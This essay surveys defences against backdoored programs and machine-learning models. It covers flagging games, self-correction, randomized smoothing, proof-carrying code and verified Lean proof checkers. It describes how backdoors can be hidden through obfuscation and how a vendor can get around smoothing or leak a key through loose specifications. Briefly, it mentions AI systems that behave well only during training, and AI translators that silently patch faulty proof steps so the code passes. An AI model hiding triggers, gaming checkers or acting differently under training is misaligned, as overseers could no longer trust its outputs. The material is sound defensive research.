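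No one appears to have proved or disproved that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient reviewer in the weights of an ordinarily trained language model. A proof of undetectability has to compare backdoored weights with honest ones. The honest weights of a random first layer follow a Gaussian distribution by design, but Eggen and colleagues note that nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

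## Catching or disarming a trigger without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether a program has a backdoor may still be able to stop the input that activates it. The proofs that backdoors can be hidden in obfuscated programs and neural networks mostly concern a reviewer who has only the program. When a triggering file arrives, the bank also has the trigger, though it does not know this. It can try to flag the file or compute the answer in a way that the backdoor cannot affect.

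### A game about a single input

Christiano and colleagues study flagging as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game returns 0 or 1 and belongs to a class that both players know, such as circuits of a certain size. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
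3. The attacker, who now knows *x*\*, chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a new random input, or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender gets the function's full description and can draw more inputs from the distribution, but never sees the other function. Random guessing wins half the time. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best attacker, who knows the defender's strategy.

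Drawing the trigger at random seriously restricts the attacker, because a real vendor chooses the trigger. Without this restriction, the game would be hopeless for the defender. For example, if the class consists of the functions that return 1 on a single input, an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing *f* could reduce the defender to guessing.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to *f* before the random input *x*\* is drawn. To change the answer on *x*\*, they almost always have to pick the function that returns 1 there. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function returns 1. If *n*-bit inputs are drawn uniformly, this strategy fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

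### Voting with unlimited computing power

How well a defender can do depends on how varied the class is, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. The VC dimension is the largest number *d* such that, on some set of *d* inputs, functions in the class produce all 2^*d* patterns of outputs. The class of functions that each return 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two inputs. A class of at most 2^*b* functions has VC dimension at most *b*.

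Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence for a defender with unlimited time is 1 − *cdε*, where *c* stays between two positive constants, or ½ if that is larger. The defender is limited by how varied the class is. Suppose the attacker makes *d* inputs equally likely, and the class contains every pattern of outputs on them. If ε is 1/*d*, the attacker can pick a random pattern and flip its output on the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender can't tell which of the two was altered.

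When ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, the defender can win by voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this *r* times with new examples, and flag the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

Each set of examples has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. Most votes are therefore based on examples that are also correct for the original function, so they tend to match its answer. With *m* − 1 examples per vote, the defender loses with probability at most 3*d*/*m* + ½*e*^(−*r*/200).

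For example, suppose *d* is 100 and ε is one in a million. With 200,000 examples per vote and 2,000 votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If *d* is 10,000, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 85%.

A backdoor that affects one input in 2²⁵⁶ is rare enough for the proof to apply to any class of programs that fit on a computer. The obstacle is that the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

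The defender can also avoid learning from examples. Christiano and colleagues describe a strategy in which the defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favoring those close to the suspect one, and compares its answer with the suspect function's. Since *f* and *f*\* are close, they give nearly the same probability of picking each function, so the attacker has little influence over the result. This strategy is almost as good as voting, but the proof loses a logarithmic factor.

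### What efficient defenders can and cannot do

The defender can vote using any efficient algorithm that learns the class in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense, which means that from random examples it almost always finds a function with as low an error rate as requested. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

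The defender can win even when no efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored *f*\* in the class that nearly agrees with the original *f*. If each program may also openly list one exception, the defender still wins by checking whether the suspicious input is that exception.

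If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender for general circuits does noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Whoever holds the secret key can turn it into a punctured key that works on every input except a chosen *x*\*. The output on *x*\* still looks random to someone with only the punctured key.

A standard way to build a puncturable pseudorandom function uses a generator that turns one seed into two, a left and a right. The secret key is the first seed. Each bit of the input selects the left or right seed for the next step, and the last seed selected is the output. The key punctured at *x*\* contains the seeds that *x*\* does not select, one from each step. These seeds are enough to compute the output on every other input, but not on *x*\*.

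The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes one pseudorandom bit with the full key. Compare it with two other obfuscated programs, padded to the same size:

- **Intermediate:** contains the key punctured at *x*\*, and the correct bit for *x*\*.
- **Backdoored:** contains the same punctured key, and the opposite bit for *x*\*.

The original and intermediate programs compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ only in the stored bit. Telling them apart would require using the punctured key to recognize the correct output on *x*\*, which is infeasible. Knowing *x*\* does not help, since it is a random input like any other.

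This theorem rules out a flagging method that works for all circuits, but the functions in the proof are unusually hard to defend. Their outputs look random, so the defender can't tell what the right output should be. A bank, by contrast, knows a good deal about what makes a payment valid. The defender in the proof could also flag the trigger easily with the original key, so records of how a program was made can be more useful than its code.

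The question is still open for many classes between these results. Christiano and colleagues single out circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but an efficient defense might still exist.

### Watching how a program reaches its answer

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can catch triggers by flagging any input that takes the tree through too many branches.

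Suppose the trigger's path has *a* branches in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored tree. At most *a* + *b* input bits determine both paths, so at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs take the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of them. If the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, *a* + *b* must be at least 60, so at least one of the paths has 30 or more branches.

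The long path is very unlikely to be in the original tree. If that tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or less than one in a million. A defender who flags every path of 30 or more branches therefore loses fewer than one game in a million. The defender runs the tree only once and needs no examples, so this is much faster than learning the tree.

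Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic, because it uses the way the program computes its answer. They also show that the obvious version for Boolean formulas fails if it flags only inputs that give some gate a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that is wrong on only one input, although every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. An equivalent formula does contain a part that is almost never true, so a defender might have to rewrite formulas before checking them.

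Christiano and colleagues are interested in mechanistic defenses because they worry about AI systems that behave well only during training. Voting would be less convincing against such systems because it relies on learning, the same process that produced the bad behavior. It also assumes that the inputs that trigger the behavior are random, and nothing makes them so here. Detecting the part of a model that recognizes training would not depend on learning or on random triggers, but few mechanistic defenses exist so far.

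### Checking a copy with an untrusted helper

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an efficient defender help from a powerful AI that may be dishonest. The defender wants a program that copies a trusted function *g*, which could be a person answering questions. The AI supplies a program *f* and claims that it computes *g*. The defender can consult *g* only before putting *f* into use. Once *f* is in use, the defender must flag a randomly chosen input *x*\* if *f* is wrong on it, but may flag at most 1% of inputs if the AI has been honest.

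The method works as follows for inputs of *n* bits:

1. The user asks *g* for the answers to *n*³ random inputs.
2. The AI counts the programs of the allowed size that match all these answers, and proves that its count is right.
3. For each new input, the AI must prove that more than 99% of those programs agree with *f*. If it does not, the user flags the input.

Programs that match so many answers agree with *g* on almost all inputs. If *f* is wrong on *x*\*, few of these programs are likely to agree with *f* on that input, and the AI cannot prove that many do. Counting the programs takes exponential work, but interactive proofs let an efficient user check the result.

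The method covers all circuits up to any fixed polynomial size, a class that an efficient defender cannot protect alone. In a comment, frisby notes that an adversary could choose both *f* and *g*, since only *x*\* has to be random. The user could also send the AI the random numbers for the later checks in advance, so the AI only has to return one proof per input.

The method is still far from usable. The post acknowledges that the AI has to do extremely hard computations, that the user needs its help on every input, and that a real adversary would choose *x*\*. The proof also requires *n*³ trusted answers, and it guarantees the 1% limit on false alarms only when *n* is at least 10,000. That means at least a trillion answers, more than any person could give.

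### Self-correction

If the right answers follow a simple enough rule, the bank can get them from a backdoored program without flagging anything. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described this approach, called self-correction, for programs with errors.

Suppose the vendor's program *F* is meant to compute a checksum *f*, a weighted sum of the numbers in a file modulo a prime. This function is linear, so *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for any two lists of numbers *x* and *r*. To find *f*(*x*), the bank draws a random list *r* and computes

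*F*(*x* + *r*) − *F*(*r*).

If both runs are correct, the result is *f*(*x*). The lists *r* and *x* + *r* are each uniformly random, whatever *x* is. If *F* is wrong on a fraction ε of all lists, each run is wrong with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds even if *x* is the trigger, because the bank almost certainly never runs *F* on *x* itself.

Repeating the calculation and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. If ε is 1%, each trial fails with probability at most 2%. The chance that at least eight of 15 trials fail is then below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

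Obfuscation cannot defeat this method, because the bank never looks at the code. But the program must be accurate on uniformly random lists, not just on realistic files. The bank must also reset the program between runs, since a program that stored *r* could subtract it from *x* + *r* and recover *x*.

How the inputs are randomized also matters. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, illustrates this with a calculator that sometimes gives wrong sums. To add *x* and *y*, the user enters *x* + *r* and *y* − *r* for several random values of *r* and takes the most common answer. This works if the errors are scattered, but every pair the user enters has the same sum, *x* + *y*. Someone could defeat the method by making the calculator wrong on all pairs with that sum, which are only one in *N* of all pairs if it calculates modulo *N*. The user can prevent this by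 entering *x* + *r* and *y* + *s*, where *r* and *s* are chosen separately at random, and subtracting the calculator's answer for *r* + *s*.

A similar method works for polynomials of degree *d* modulo a large enough prime. The bank draws a random line through *x*, runs the program at *d* + 1 other points on the line, and uses the outputs to work out the value at *x*. Each point is uniformly random on its own, so if the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(*d* + 1)) of inputs, all the runs are correct with probability at least ⅔. For a cubic polynomial, that means four runs and an error rate of at most one in 12.

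### Cleaning a model without inspecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues extend self-correction to machine learning, where the right answers may be noisy and nobody has an exact formula for them. They require the cleaned answers to be nearly the same whichever accurate model the vendor supplied, so the vendor has almost no influence over any one answer, even if some answers are wrong. The defender can check the model's accuracy on trusted examples, but must assume that the true function has a suitable form.

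The first case is a function that is close to linear on real numbers. Adding a random *r* to the input no longer works, because the result may fall outside the region where the model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through *x* and extend the model's values at those points along the line to *x*. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random within the region. They repeat this process and take the median of the results.

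This magnifies small errors, because random points in many dimensions tend to be far from *x*. In a 100-dimensional ball, only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume is within half a radius of the center. To guarantee answers within δ on all inputs, a model that takes *n* numbers must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most of them. If *n* is 100 and the bank can tolerate errors of up to $1, the model must be accurate to a twentieth of a cent on most inputs. A vendor can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted error. A second version removes any systematic bias, but it needs trusted examples and assumes that the noise in the true data is not malicious.

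The number of runs does not grow with *n*, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples proportional to *n*. The saving is modest because linear models are easy to train anyway. The saving is larger for polynomials of degree *d*, which take about *n*^*d* examples to learn, but the errors can then grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*. For a quadratic function of 100 numbers, that factor is 160,000, before counting constants.

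For functions of yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can clean a whole model at once. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the input bits. Their method requires every weight in the true function to be either zero or at least τ in size. An accurate model has nearly the same weights as the true function, so its large weights belong to the same parities however the vendor tampered with it. The defender finds those parities by running the model, then estimates their weights from trusted examples.

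This can be much faster than training. Decision trees of depth log₂ *n* qualify, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random examples alone. But the model has to be extremely accurate. For trees of depth 10 on 1,024 input bits, the proof holds only if the model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

Methods that only run the model need some assumption about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a theorem by Vitaly Feldman that, for arbitrary data, a learner who can query a function has essentially no advantage over one who only gets random examples. Without such an assumption, cleaning a suspect model would take about as much work as training a new one.

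They assume that the attacker can choose any input to target but has no control over the data. This is almost the reverse of the flagging game, where the attacker controls the data distribution but not the trigger.

### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defense for functions that change little between nearby inputs. The bank adds random noise to many copies of each input, runs the model on them and combines the answers. This technique is called randomized smoothing, and in 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how much protection it gives classifiers. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction *p* of the noisy copies get the same answer. The combined answer then stays the same for any change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left.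 For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, that length is about 0.64.

The bank must therefore know how large a change the backdoor uses. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a vendor who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and that enough noise to stop that backdoor might make the model useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes an even simpler way around smoothing. A vendor who wants the wrong answer for one particular person can corrupt the model on every input near that person's data. The model then gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, while its average accuracy barely changes. Self-correction avoids this problem because it runs the model on inputs from the whole range.

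### Is flagging easier than answering?

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two tasks. In detection, a defender must flag any input on which a model is wrong. In mitigation, the defender must either flag such an input or answer it correctly. For classification, where each input has one correct answer, they prove that one task is possible exactly when the other is. A defender who can detect errors can mitigate them by using the model's answer whenever there is no flag. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate errors can detect them by flagging any input on which their own answer differs from the model's.

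Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the model's developer is honest, so their theorem does not cover backdoors. But comparing answers still works with self-correction. Self-correction disarms the trigger, and the bank can also catch it with one extra run of *F*, directly on *x*. If the result differs from the corrected checksum, *F* is almost certainly wrong on *x*.

When a model generates text, two different answers may both be good, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which a defender can mitigate an attack but cannot detect it. The task's questions have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to a question at level *k* is a new question about √*k* levels higher. An attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until a question is too hard for the model, and encryption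 hides the question's level from the defender. If the model was trained on a million examples, the defender needs only on the order of a thousand new ones to answer that question, but cannot tell that it was too hard for the model.

### The structure of ordinary software

Self-correction suits some parts of ordinary programs, such as totals, weighted checksums, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, because they are linear. The payment checker's verdict is not linear, and there is no evident way to work out whether one file is valid from the verdicts on random files. Smoothing does not help either, because changing one digit of an account number can make a valid payment invalid. A bank could use the vendor's program only for the linear calculations and write the final comparison itself, but that would leave most of the checking to the bank.

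Counting branches would be easy if the vendor supplied a decision tree, but the proof assumes uniformly random inputs. Real payment files resemble one another, so many of them may follow long paths even through a tree with no hidden trigger.

Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has a useful version of the structure that makes self-correction possible. To self-correct a language model, a defender would need to turn a prompt into several others, each of which looks like a typical random prompt on its own, and then combine the answers. Paraphrasing does not achieve this, because every paraphrase of a question about a particular company is still about that company, and a backdoor triggered by the subject would affect them all.

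## Asking for a proof along with the program

In most of these results, a reviewer receives a program from someone who may be hostile and has to judge it without the author's help. But if the payment checker is safe, the vendor should know why. The bank can require the vendor to write that reason down as a proof that a computer can check, and refuse any program that arrives without one.

### Proof-carrying code

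George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s. In the scheme Necula describes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the customer first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what a program may do. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The customer runs a proof checker once and can then run the program any number of times.

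Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of an operating system that keeps a table with one entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. Users may install their own code in the core of the system. This code may read its user's entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a user submits this program:

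1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, stop.
3. Write a new value to the data word.

The operating system works backward through the instructions to compute a statement that the producer has to prove. Step 3 needs permission to write to the data word, but only when the tag is not zero, because of step 2. Step 1 needs permission to read the tag. The producer therefore has to prove that the program may read the tag and, if the tag is not zero, may write to the data word. This follows directly from the policy, so the proof is very short. If the producer deletes step 2, they have to prove that the program may always write to the data word, which does not follow from the policy, so no valid proof exists.

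The operating system computes the statement to be proved from the machine code it received, so a producer cannot attach a proof about some other program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the resulting program still obeys the policy.

Loops are harder because the producer must supply an invariant for each one (a fact that holds at the start of every pass) and prove that each pass preserves it. Necula calls finding invariants the main difficulty in certifying programs. The producer can make finding them easier by adding checks to the program, such as a test that an array index is in range before each use.

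Checking a proof takes little work by comparison. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The checker took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the standard system of the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. Necula estimates that a simple version of the core proof checker takes a couple of pages of code.

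### Why Rice's theorem and obfuscation do not prevent this

Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the bank only has to check proofs and may turn away safe programs that come without one.

Obfuscation does not help a dishonest vendor who must supply a proof with the program. Suppose the policy is that the payment checker never accepts an invalid file. No efficient reviewer can tell an obfuscated checker with a live trigger from a clean one, but the checker with the trigger violates the policy. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no proof exists that this checker satisfies the policy.

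An honest vendor can still obfuscate its program if it gives the bank the readable source, the proof for that source, and the obfuscator's random choices. The bank can then rebuild the obfuscated program itself. Someone also has to prove, once, that the obfuscator never changes what a program computes. This method reveals the source to the bank. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle keep it hidden, but would require an enormous amount of computation.

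### Safe programs that may have no short proof

Some clean circuits probably have no short proof, since otherwise NP would equal coNP.

The dead test from the obfuscation argument may be an example. The program containing it is almost certainly safe, but a proof would have to show that none of the 2¹²⁸ seeds produces the random constant *y*, and the only obvious way to do that is to try them all. The bank loses nothing by refusing this program, since an honest vendor can delete the test. A useful program is more likely to have a proof, because its author usually had some reason to think it would work.

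### Counting the triggers with an untrusted prover

If the bank can ask questions, it can check that a program has no triggers even when no short written proof exists. In an interactive proof, an efficient verifier sends random challenges to a powerful prover and checks the replies. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the main tool, the sum-check protocol, in 1990. It lets the verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of bits without adding up the values itself.

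Suppose a file has only two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the circuit that compares the program with its specification outputs 1 when "*x*₁ and *x*₂ and not *x*₁" is true. This never happens, so there are no triggers. To turn the condition into a polynomial, replace "and" with multiplication and "not *x*₁" with 1 − *x*₁:

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂(1 − *x*₁).

For bits, *g* is 1 on a trigger and 0 otherwise, so the sum of its four values is the number of triggers. The polynomial also has values when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are other numbers, which is what makes the protocol work. The vendor claims that the sum is 0. With all arithmetic modulo 101, the exchange goes as follows:

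1. The vendor sends the polynomial *s*₁(*X*) = *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1), which is *X* − *X*².
2. The bank checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes *s*₁(5) = −20, which is 81 modulo 101. The vendor must now show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 81.
3. The vendor sends *s*₂(*X*) = *g*(5, *X*), which is 81*X*.
4. The bank checks that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 81. It picks another random number, say 7, and computes *s*₂(7) = 567, which is 62 modulo 101.
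5. The bank computes *g*(5, 7) itself from the formula. The result is −140, which is also 62 modulo 101, so the bank accepts.

Now suppose the condition is just "*x*₁ and *x*₂", so that *g* = *x*₁*x*₂ and the file with both bits set to 1 is a trigger. The true *s*₁ is *X*, but sending it would expose the trigger, because *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 1. The vendor has to send a false polynomial, such as 0. When the bank picks 5, the vendor is committed to claiming that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 0, although the sum is really 5. The vendor must then send a second false polynomial, perhaps 0 again. When the bank picks 7, this polynomial gives 0, but the bank computes *g*(5, 7) = 35 and rejects the program.

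The vendor can deceive the bank only if the bank happens to pick a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. Here the bank accepts only polynomials of degree 1 or less, and two different ones agree on at most one of the 101 numbers. Over two rounds, the vendor's chance of success is at most 2/101, or about 2%, even with unlimited computing power.

A larger prime makes the chance negligible. The prime must also exceed the number of possible inputs, because 101 triggers would count as 0 modulo 101. For a real circuit, the bank adds a variable for every gate to keep the degree low. A circuit with a million gates then needs about a million rounds, which is slow but possible.

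The vendor has the harder job, because writing *s*₁ requires adding up *g* over every setting of the other variables. With 40 input bits, that takes about a trillion evaluations, which is feasible. With the 8,000 bits of a payment file, it is infeasible unless the program's structure allows a shortcut. In general, the prover must count the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. A vendor may therefore know why a program is safe but be unable to act as the prover.

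### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the statement it proves. Suppose a bank buys a sorting program and specifies that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. A program that replaces every number with 0, turning 30, 10, 20 into 0, 0, 0, meets this specification, and a vendor can easily prove it. The specification should also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value appears equally often in both.

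This is still not enough if the program sorts payments by amount. Suppose the input is 30 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If the specification mentions only amounts, the program may return 10 to Alice and 30 to Bob. The amounts are in order and none is missing, but each person gets the wrong amount. The specification has to require that the output be a permutation of the input payments, including their recipients.

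Even then, the program may put payments of equal amounts in any order, and a vendor can use that freedom to leak information. There are more than 2²⁵⁶ ways to order 58 equal payments, so a program with access to a 256-bit key could encode the whole key in their order. The bank can prevent this by requiring equal payments to stay in their original order, which leaves exactly one correct output for each input. The program could still leak information through its running time, unless the specification covers that too. A vendor could restrict any of these tricks to files that carry a trigger, so that tests would not reveal them.

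The policies that Necula and Lee used mostly concern memory. A payment checker could come with a valid proof that it never touches memory it shouldn't, and still accept every file that carries the secret number *s*.

Mathematicians who use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly. But the statement of an AI-generated proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all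 the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases.

Sometimes the proof is of a different statement from the one the reader expects. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily assume it.

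Even when the formal statement is correct and the proof passes the checker, the written proof may be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not follow the written proof published with it. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean may repair or replace a faulty step to make the code pass, which proves the theorem in Lean but leaves the error in the written argument. A bank should worry about a similar mismatch when a vendor proves that source code is safe but delivers a compiled program, which may not match the source. Necula's method avoids this problem by checking the machine code itself.

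### Trusting the checker

The customer also has to trust the proof checker. If the checker accepts one proof of a false statement, a vendor may be able to use that proof to "prove" anything, including that a backdoored program is safe.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one expression, and nanoda checked it but accepted it because of an error elsewhere in its code. Developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, and they released a fix for the kernel within an hour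 of receiving a short proof that isolated the problem. An AI specialized in cybersecurity then found more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

One remedy is to prove the checker correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes first trying to build a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran. This was too slow, so he built con-leche, a checker with a single proof covering every run. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a false statement if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

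The proof covers con-leche's source code, not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions in the same way for both to accept the same false proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The first famous test of these tools came a few weeks later, on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), it came with a four-page note but no conventional paper.

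The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers checked the statement, confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement, and ran several checkers on the proof, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines.

The statement was the easy part, because it is only a few lines long and Alpöge had not written it. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it in print well before the proof existed. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

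People still had to judge whether those lines, and the definitions behind them, mean what mathematicians mean. The release also included proofs of theorems about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements of these theorems were Alpöge's own. Two of the statements use a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that lie off the expected line, and they would be false if "less than" were changed to "less than or equal to".

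Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the technical checks. Several of them would catch a dishonest producer:

- **Unchanged library.** All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition to make the theorem easier.
- **No extra assumptions.** The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A cheat could otherwise add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.
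- **Matching statements.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- **Independent checkers.** Nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three.

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so in principle the release could have attacked the computer checking it. The checkers therefore ran on an exported copy, a 62-gigabyte file of logical steps that contains no executable code. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped produce the proof. But dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and third parties contributed several of the checkers.

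The bank could follow the same procedure, but it would have more to specify. Once the checkers accept a mathematical proof, only the truth of the theorem matters, and an odd or pointless passage in the proof does no harm. But the bank has to run the payment checker on real files, so any behavior the specification doesn't cover can still affect its customers.

### AI systems that write verified code

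In 1996, Necula and Lee wrote that the difficulty of generating proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely. Verification remained laborious for decades. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

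Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well models write programs and proofs. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, published a few months later, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models a formal specification and asked them to write both the program and its proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which fills in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and on 27% in Lean. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

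These rates are now out of date. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent in 2026, although de Moura notes that Breitner supervised the work heavily. One success is not enough to estimate a new rate, but con-leche is far more complicated than a typical benchmark task.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. The best model tested in *VERINA* wrote inadequate specifications for about half the tasks, and a vendor's AI could write one that permits a backdoor. The bank should therefore write the specification itself, or at least read it closely. Exploiting a bug in the proof checker may also be easier for an AI than finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked.

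### Explanations that fall short of proof

A neural network may have neither a precise specification nor a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks whether a weaker kind of evidence always exists. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

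The center's conjecture applies this to reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backward. Let *C* be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which receives *C* and an advice string π, such that:

- for every *C* with property *P*, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
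- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

Property *P* would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none does is about *e*^(−2ⁿ), which is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁴ for *n* = 10. Some simple circuits have the property, such as one that flips every bit. The advice string would identify the structure that gives a circuit the property.

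The center lets *V* accept some circuits without the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random circuits. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. An earlier version of the conjecture used the property "always outputs 1", but a verifier could test for that by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any advice. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

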